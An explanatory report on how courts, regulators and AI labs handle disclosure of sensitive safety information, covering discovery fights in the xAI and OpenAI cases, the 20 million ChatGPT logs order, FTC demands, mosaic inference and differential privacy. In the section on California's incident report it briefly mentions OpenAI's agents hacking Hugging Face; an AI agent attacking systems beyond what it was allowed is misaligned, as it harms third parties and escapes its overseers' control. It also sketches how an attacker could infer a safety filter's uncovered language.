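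A judge could avoid much of this problem by appointing a neutral expert to run 1,000 questions through the filter and report only the result. If the filter blocked 940 of them, its true block rate would probably be between 92% and 96%, well below the advertised 99%. The rival would learn this without anyone on its side seeing the prompts. But neither side could easily check the expert's work, and judges rarely appoint neutral experts.

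A judge can punish a breach by ordering payment of legal fees, treating disputed facts as proven, dismissing a claim or holding someone in contempt of court. In 2012, during Apple's patent suit against Samsung, Samsung's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, failed to black out all the confidential license terms in an expert report, and dozens of Samsung employees gained access to it. In 2014 a judge ordered the firm to pay more than $2 million in costs to Apple and Nokia, whose license terms had also leaked.

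The breach became known over a year after the mistake, when Nokia reported that a Samsung executive had claimed during a negotiation to know the terms. If the executive had said nothing, the breach might have gone unnoticed. Sanctions therefore work best alongside controls that keep most people from seeing the files.

### xAI's request for OpenAI's source code

Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, arguing that the deal to put ChatGPT on iPhones unfairly shut out xAI's chatbot, Grok. The plaintiffs asked for OpenAI's source code to show that Apple could have included Grok too.

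On January 22, 2026, Magistrate Judge Hal Ray denied xAI's request for OpenAI's source code. Ray found that the code had no clear bearing on whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok. OpenAI had already handed over technical documents about how its software connects to the iPhone, and had offered to agree that neither side would rely on source code. Even if the code were relevant, Ray wrote, xAI would first have to show that it had tried to get what it needed from less sensitive material.

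This is a good rule for any disclosure channel. A rival that wants to know whether a filter works can start with its failure rates. If the rival rejects every substitute for the filter itself, it probably has another purpose.

The ruling didn't end discovery in the case. In June 2026 the district judge upheld another of Ray's decisions, which made Musk's emails subject to discovery, according to MacTech (2026). Singapore also rejected xAI's requests for documents from companies there.

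A competitor also needs a claim that survives dismissal. In a separate suit, xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the case because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to steal anything.

### What became public in Musk v. OpenAI

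Musk helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and its leaders, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission for profit.

Discovery orders in July 2025 required both sides to produce documents. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the board's brief removal of Sam Altman, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). A magistrate judge also held Musk responsible for producing his business emails from across the companies he helps run, according to *Musk’s Business Emails Subject To Email Discovery In AI Suit* (Mealey's, 2025).

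A competitor risks much less by filing a records request than by suing, because a requester never has to open its own files. At the April 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, his lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination. Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* that this opened the door to evidence about his $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI. Musk also answered "Partly" when asked whether xAI had trained Grok on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

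Documents exchanged in discovery usually stay private until someone files them in court or shows them at trial. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court let a judge bar a newspaper from publishing what it had learned through discovery. Trial exhibits are normally public. Those from the Musk case, listed by The Verge (2026), include a June 2015 email in which Altman set out a plan for what became OpenAI and told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Earlier filings had made public a deposition in which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, described a memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

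This material helps outsiders judge whether OpenAI's leaders kept their promises, but it contains little about how well the company's safeguards work. Musk's lawyers did not need to prove that a filter failed, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept arguments about human extinction out of the trial. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, as quoted in NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

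A judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI has since ordered the company to hand over depositions from Musk's case, according to MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions*. Even when a court bars recipients from using documents in another lawsuit, the judge in that lawsuit can still order the documents' owner to produce them.

A party seeking documents from someone else's lawsuit still has to justify the request. Law360's *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight* reports that a judge refused OpenAI's request for material from a copyright case against Meta, asking why OpenAI needed the information and whether it would duplicate what the company already had.

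### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A party can also subpoena people outside the lawsuit. In August 2025, OpenAI served two subpoenas on Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that had campaigned for California's SB 53. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that one was for Encode and the other for Calvin personally.

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another critic, received a nearly identical demand. The Decoder reports that it covered all the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and others.

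Calvin called the subpoenas an attempt to intimidate critics into silence. Encode had three full-time employees, and in a thread that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin described the episode as the most stressful period of his career.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He also said having a sheriff deliver a subpoena was standard procedure.

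In a lawsuit against Musk, it was fair to ask whether he had funded the groups. A request for a critic's conversations with lawmakers about a safety bill is much harder to justify, because those conversations would show what the group thought of the bill whether or not Musk had funded the group.

The judges never decided whether these demands were proper. Calvin says that Encode sent a written objection and that OpenAI never replied. Magistrate Judge Hixson did limit OpenAI's wider search for evidence about Musk. On August 29, 2025, he ruled that further discovery into Musk's bid for OpenAI and any role Meta played in it had to wait, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025).

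Federal rules made it fairly easy for Encode to refuse. Someone outside a lawsuit who objects to a document subpoena in time doesn't have to comply unless a judge orders them to. The party that sent the subpoena must avoid imposing an undue burden, and a judge can make that party pay if it doesn't.

A small group still needs a lawyer to know how courts control the use of documents it hands over. In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, the law professor James Grimmelmann says that complying with a demand for documents and fighting it would both be expensive, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. Requiring a large company to pay an outsider's reasonable costs in advance would protect small groups better than reimbursing them, since a group with three employees may give in before it is repaid.

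### The 20 million ChatGPT conversations

ChatGPT users had the most private information at stake in the copyright suit that the New York Times and other news organizations brought against OpenAI, even though the users weren't parties to the case. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep conversation logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) explains. In November, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million logs.

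OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations involving the plaintiffs' work. In its objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that by the plaintiffs' own account, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations (200 to 1,200) might show ChatGPT reciting their articles. In a later filing, OpenAI (2025) also opposed giving the same logs to the plaintiffs in a related class action.

Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Wang had reasoned that conversations without copied text could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defense. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026), she relied on three safeguards: a sample of 20 million chat logs instead of tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order.

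According to Pearl Cohen, Stein also found that users had weaker privacy interests than people whose phone calls were secretly recorded, because users had voluntarily shared their conversations with OpenAI. That comparison helps less than the safeguards do, because a user who described an illness to a chatbot didn't choose to show it to a newspaper's lawyers, and the details might identify the user even without a name.

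OpenAI is also an imperfect defender of its users' privacy. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect and keep so much data.

OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word copies in the sample of 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). At that rate, a sample of one million would have contained about one copy on average, with a 30% chance of containing none. The same arithmetic applies to rare dangerous answers, so a safety investigator may also need millions of conversations. A neutral expert could search them on OpenAI's computers and give the parties only the relevant ones.

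On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI also had to hand over parts of its president Greg Brockman's journal, which had surfaced in Musk's case. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) reports that Wang found the company's designated witness too poorly prepared for a fair examination.

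The plaintiffs have also asked for sanctions. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* describes their allegation that OpenAI deleted logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search for their content. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in early November 2026, the court had not yet ruled on whether the main issues needed a trial.

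### When secrecy hides a danger

Protective orders can hide a safety problem from the people it endangers. In the earlier example, suppose the rival's lawyers learn that the filter fails 40% of the time in Swahili. Under a strict order, they can't warn the public or a regulator. If the case settles, they destroy their copies and the filter may stay broken.

This has happened with other products. In its 2019 series *Hidden Injustice*, Reuters examined 115 of the largest groups of US lawsuits over defective products and found that judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health or safety in about half of them, in most cases without explaining why.

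Those numbers don't show how many injuries earlier disclosure would have prevented, because regulators may already have known about some of the dangers. A Federal Judicial Center study by Reagan and colleagues (2004) found sealed settlements in fewer than one in 200 federal civil cases, and the original complaint was nearly always public. But the study counted only settlements filed with a court, and most parties settle privately. A public complaint also contains accusations, while the best evidence is usually in the company's files.

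Without protective orders, companies would probably fight over every document, as defenders of the orders argue. A lawsuit in which a lab contested all 6,000 documents might take years. That is a reason to keep the files from competitors and the public, but it doesn't justify keeping them from a safety regulator.

The case of General Motors' faulty ignition switches shows what a regulator can do with such evidence. Brooke Melton died in a 2010 crash, and her family sued GM. Their lawyer, Lance Cooper, learned that the company had quietly changed the switch. The family settled confidentially in 2013. After GM announced a recall in February 2014, Cooper wrote to the federal auto safety agency that the recall left out other affected cars. GM added more models within a week, though Cooper's letter may not have been the only reason. A compensation fund later linked 124 deaths to the switch.

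In 2016 the agency recommended that every protective order and settlement include a clause letting the parties share safety information with the agency. The Sunshine in Litigation Act, a bill that members of Congress have introduced repeatedly since the 1990s, would go further by voiding agreements that stop a party from telling regulators what it learned.

AI cases need the same rule. A rival could abuse it by sending a regulator a few misleading pages, so the rule should require the sender to tell the lab what it sent and let the lab send the regulator the rest. The regulator should also keep the documents exempt from public records requests for a limited time. Voiding secrecy promises would stop a rival from demanding a larger settlement in return for its silence, because the lab could not enforce the rival's promise to stay silent.

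### How the FTC's demands differ

A regulator with its own power to compel documents can obtain them without a lawsuit. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each on October 14, 2026. The agency asked for marketing materials as well as records of incidents, so it can compare what the labs told customers with what they knew.

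| | Discovery | FTC demand |
|---|---|---|
| What must exist first | A lawsuit | An investigation |
| Who reads the files | The opponent's lawyers and experts | FTC staff |
| Who first rules on objections | A judge | The commission itself |
| What happens if the lab refuses | The judge can order it to comply | The FTC must ask a court to enforce the demand |
| When the public may see the files | When a party files them in court | Usually only if the FTC sues |

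Competitors get nothing directly from an FTC demand, and the law exempts the documents from public records requests. The lab has less protection against the FTC itself, because the FTC is the first to rule on objections to its own demands.

The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic had warned it would probably face disproportionate government scrutiny. The timing is weak evidence that the FTC was singling Anthropic out, since OpenAI had received the same kind of document demand and the FTC said people at other AI companies also had to testify.

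*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers the evaluator METR. A nondisclosure agreement generally doesn't excuse an evaluator from complying with a legal demand, so labs may show evaluators less if they expect the government to collect what they share. The FTC could reduce that risk by asking the lab for its own files and asking the evaluator only for what the lab can't supply.

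The FTC can also compel answers for a general study, as it did with patent assertion firms. In September 2025 it voted 3–0 to send such orders to seven chatbot companies, asking among other things how they limit harm to children. An AI regulator could use the same power to ask every lab the same questions, which would make it harder to single out a critic or a political opponent.

### Which controls work without a judge

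An isolated computer makes copying difficult even if no judge ever punishes a breach. Without a lawsuit, a lab could offer one to a researcher, or to a rival that wants to check a safety claim. The two sides could also agree to let only outside experts read the files, or jointly hire a neutral expert.

A private limit on use is weaker than a court's, because a contractual penalty deters little if the lab is unlikely to detect misuse. If the rival refused to pay, the lab would also have to sue to collect, while a judge supervising a lawsuit can hold a rival in contempt for violating the limit.

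A signed statement of purpose is worth requiring if the signer has something to lose. A law firm or university that signs a false statement could lose access to every lab's sensitive files, but that threat does little to deter someone who can apply again under another name.

Only a court, or a regulator whose orders a court will enforce, can force an unwilling lab to hand over a damaging test result or let an outsider make the final decision on whether the result is relevant. A private agreement cannot give anyone these powers.

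## How harmless answers can add up to a secret

Judges, records officers and lab staff mostly decide requests one at a time. That is safe only if each answer is harmless when combined with everything else the requester knows. A rival that can't get a secret document may still work out its contents from several answers that nobody had a reason to refuse.

Suppose a regulator publishes only the yearly total of incidents at five labs, which is 23. Labs A, B, C and D had 3, 5, 2 and 6 incidents. Lab A can subtract its own count and learn that the other four had 20 between them. If A, B, C and D share their counts, which add up to 16, they learn that the fifth lab had seven, even though the regulator named no lab and each of the four revealed only its own figure. Anyone can do the same subtraction if the four labs each mention their counts in public, even if they never conspire.

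### California's first anonymous report

Starting January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Legislature required the information to be "anonymized and aggregated" but defined neither word.

The incident totals will probably be tiny. California said that even the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the reporting threshold in its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). If the total is one, the lab that reported the incident learns that the office reviewed none from its competitors. Readers who saw the incident in the news may also be able to name the lab.

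Suppose the office reviewed three incidents across five labs. Four of the labs had two incidents between them and share their counts with each other, and the fifth lab had one. If the office published the total, the four labs could subtract their own incidents and learn the fifth lab's count. To make this harder, the office could group incidents together, give a range or wait before publishing.

| What the office publishes | What the four labs learn about the fifth |
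|---|---|
| An exact total for each type of incident | It had one incident, and of which type |
| One exact total for all types | It had one incident |
| A range, "0 to 4" | It had none, one or two |
| One exact total, two years late | It had one incident two years ago |

The range hides the most, but it keeps legislators from learning whether there were any incidents. Starting the range at one would tell them, but then the other four labs, if they had no incidents, would know that the fifth had at least one. A delay only keeps a rival from using the news while the model is still on sale.

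The office should probably publish the exact total and warn each lab that competitors may work out its count. A count can embarrass a lab, but it doesn't help anyone attack a model. Incident details might help an attacker, so they need more care.

The state's attorney general must publish a similar report about warnings from lab employees, and the case for hiding small numbers is much stronger there. If the report mentioned one warning about biology tests, a lab with a five-person biology team would have five suspects. The law forbids including anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, so the attorney general may have to give a range or leave out the warning's subject.

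Larger numbers would make the incident report easier to protect. In November 2026 the state recommended expanding incident reporting, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents broadly, including events that could have caused harm but didn't. If labs reported 420 such events a year, a published range of 400 to 450 would show the public roughly how common they were and still leave the fifth lab's count uncertain.

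Other states' reports could undo this protection. Illinois, like New York, has adopted a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment. If one state published an exact total for five labs and another published an exact total for the same five plus a sixth, anyone could subtract the first total from the second to get the sixth lab's count.

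### Rebuilding a dataset from its totals

Subtraction reveals more when requesters can choose which totals to ask for. Suppose a lab lets researchers count users in its chat records. One researcher asks how many users received dangerous advice about medicine, and the lab answers 412. The researcher then asks for the same count excluding people over 90 in a certain village, and the lab answers 411. If only one person over 90 lives there, the researcher has learned that this person received the advice. A rule against publishing small counts wouldn't have helped, because both totals are large.

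A requester can also do this without ever asking for two nearly identical groups. Let three people, X, Y and Z, each have a secret value of 0 or 1, and suppose the lab reveals these sums:

$$X+Y=1,\qquad Y+Z=1,\qquad X+Z=2.$$

The last sum is 2, so X and Z must both be 1, which leaves 0 for Y.

A requester can combine harmless answers into a secret even when the answers contain small errors. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) modeled a database as a row of $n$ secret zeros and ones. A requester picks any group of entries and gets their sum, with some error. Dinur and Nissim proved that the errors must be on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ to protect the entries. If the errors are much smaller, a requester who asks enough questions can rebuild nearly the whole row.

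The attack works by elimination. The requester discards any guess at the row if its sum for some group differs from the answer by more than the error allows. A guess that is wrong in many places will fail this test for some groups, so after enough questions, every remaining guess is close to the truth. Dinur and Nissim also found a way to do this quickly, without trying every possible row.

For 10,000 people, $\sqrt{n}$ is 100. Rounding each answer to the nearest ten changes it by at most five, far less than 100, so it would not protect them against someone who can ask thousands of questions, though someone who can ask only ten would learn much less. *What is Aggregate?*, a set of lecture notes from 2021, accordingly calls privacy an "exhaustible resource".

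### Differential privacy

Outside knowledge makes the problem harder, because the data holder can't know what a requester has already read. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, give newspapers, medical studies and labor statistics as examples of such knowledge. They argue for differential privacy, which limits what an answer adds to a requester's knowledge about any one person, whatever the requester already knew.

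The method adds random noise to each answer. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two versions of a dataset that differ only in one person's data, and let $M$ be the procedure that produces the answer. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible answers,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

In other words, one person's data can make any answer at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy.

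One person can change a count by at most one. To protect a count, the lab adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. The average size of the noise is $1/\varepsilon$, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 gives an average error of ten. The two answers about medical advice might then be 405 and 419 instead of 412 and 411. Each is close enough for research, but the difference between them reveals almost nothing about the person in the village.

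The privacy loss from successive answers adds up, so the lab can set a budget for the total. The table shows the most a requester could learn about one person, starting from a 50% belief that the person received the advice.

| Answers at $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Total $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 10 | 1 | 73% |
| 30 | 3 | 95% |
| 50 | 5 | 99% |

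With a budget of 1, the lab would answer ten questions and then stop. It should save its answers and send the same one to anyone who repeats a question. If it added fresh noise each time, a requester could ask the same question 100 times and average out most of the noise.

### Millions of users, but only five labs

Differential privacy suits chat records because an average error of ten hardly matters in a count of 50,000 users. It would have been less useful in the newspapers' suit against OpenAI, because it protects only statistics, and the lawyers needed to read the conversations themselves. A lab using it must count users rather than conversations, or limit how many conversations each user contributes, since one person may have thousands.

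Adding noise to the total works badly when there are only five labs. To hide a lab's whole record, the noise has to be large enough to mask the most incidents that any one lab could add to the total. If that is ten incidents, the average error at $\varepsilon=1$ is ten, and a true total of 23 might be reported as 12 or 35.

The regulator could instead add only enough noise to hide a single incident, which reduces the average error to one. But this protects a lab with seven incidents much less, and small totals would still be too unreliable for a governor to act on. After rounding, a true total of three would be wrong 61% of the time, and a year without incidents would appear to have at least one 30% of the time.

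Differential privacy also can't hide a weakness in a safeguard. It protects facts about individuals while letting researchers learn facts about the whole group. If a filter misses dangerous questions in Swahili, the pattern spans thousands of conversations, so a differentially private count would reveal it accurately.

### Keeping track of what has gone out

Suppose a lab tells a journalist that its biology filter covers all but one of the languages its model supports. A month later, it tells a customer that the filter covers every European and Asian language the model supports. Each answer seems safe on its own, but SB 53 requires the lab to publish the list of supported languages, and Swahili is the only one from outside Europe and Asia. An attacker who has both answers can therefore work out that the filter doesn't cover Swahili.

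A log of everything the lab has released, including its public documents, would let staff notice this before sending the second answer. They can't compare every combination, because 500 past answers form 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million groups of three. They could instead list perhaps 20 facts the lab must protect and check whether each new answer, combined with the log, would reveal one.

Software may eventually help. In *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk*, Rollings and Oard treat the task as blocking the chains of facts that would let a reader infer a secret. They note that manual review is so expensive that much harmless material is never reviewed or released.

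Few people should have access to the full log. A lab can publish a shorter version, but it should expect competitors to read it.

Limits on each requester don't stop people from combining their answers. If ten people each spend a privacy budget of 1 on the same dataset and share the results, their combined privacy loss is 10. The lab should therefore set one shared budget for everyone who might be working together. If requesters are anonymous, they should all share one budget.

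A shared budget creates a new way to abuse the channel, because a rival could use it up on pointless questions to keep researchers from asking better ones. The lab can reserve part of the budget for vetted researchers and publish every answer, so that nobody has to use more of the budget to ask the same question again.

More simply, a regulator could publish the same table on the same date each year and refuse custom totals, so requesters can't choose groups to subtract. Corrections should also wait for the next table. SB 53 lets labs amend their incident reports, and if a total rose from 23 to 24 the day after one lab announced an amendment, readers could tell whose incident it was.

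Refusals also have to follow a fixed rule. If a lab answers "no" every month when asked whether it had an incident, then declines to comment in June, the requester can infer that it had one in June.

### The mosaic argument

Intelligence agencies have long refused to release individually harmless information on the grounds that it could be dangerous in combination. *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Pozen, 2005) explains that items of little use on their own can become valuable when someone combines them. An agency might refuse to release the date of a meeting because a foreign spy who already had the guest list and location could use it to work out the meeting's purpose.

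In 1982, FBI director William Webster published an article about Operation Mosaic, a test of what people could learn from seemingly harmless records the bureau had released. Judge Williams recounts this in *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (D.C. Cir. 2019), a case about a later request for the FBI's files on the theory that such records can together reveal a secret. The court reversed a ruling in the bureau's favor because the bureau hadn't adequately explained its handling of those files.

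AI makes combining records much easier. HSToday's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks* describes a researcher's warning that people can file many requests, then use AI to reconstruct sensitive law-enforcement information from the results.

Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls it uncontroversial that harmless facts can combine to reveal a secret, but points out that officials usually use this idea to justify something, such as withholding a record. An official can always imagine some unknown fact that would make a record dangerous, and a requester can't prove that no such fact exists. Pozen considers the theory essentially valid but objects that agencies have applied it in ways that nobody could prove wrong, and more aggressively since September 11, 2001. He wants judges to examine these claims more closely than precedent requires.

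In February 2026, a federal judge let the FBI withhold even the total it had paid Twitter each quarter from 2016 to 2023 for handling legal demands, FOIA Advisor reports. The public already knew that the FBI made such demands, but 32 consecutive quarterly totals could also show when its use of them rose and fell.

An AI lab that makes the mosaic argument should have to be at least that specific. It should tell the appeal body what secret is at risk, what the other pieces are and where an attacker could get them. In the Swahili case, the lab could do so in three sentences. A lab that can't identify any other piece should release the answer.

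### Certified answers and cryptographic proofs

A lab can also keep its individual test results private. An independent examiner could read them and certify only whether the filter blocks at least 95% of dangerous questions in every supported language. If it doesn't, the public would learn of the weakness, but attackers wouldn't learn which language to try.

Yes-or-no answers can add up as well. Someone who can choose the cutoff could ask whether the block rate is above 50%, then, if it is, whether it is above 75%, and so on. After seven answers, they would know the rate to within one percentage point. The regulator should therefore choose the questions and cutoffs in advance.

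California may soon have people to do this work. Its governor has ordered state agencies to speed up two new laws, one creating a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems and the other a state registry of AI auditors.

Cryptography could remove some of the need to trust an examiner. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang demonstrated a system called zkLLM on language models with up to 13 billion weights. The model's owner first publishes a commitment, a short string that ties the owner to one set of weights without revealing them. The owner can then use zkLLM to prove in under 15 minutes that a particular output came from that model.

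Such a proof doesn't show that the output is safe or that the test questions were good. It also doesn't show that customers are using the same model, unless the lab also proves the outputs customers receive. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 test questions would take 250 hours, and the leading labs' models are probably far larger than the ones Sun, Li and Zhang used. An examiner with access to the model could run the same questions in an afternoon, but the public would have to take the examiner's word.
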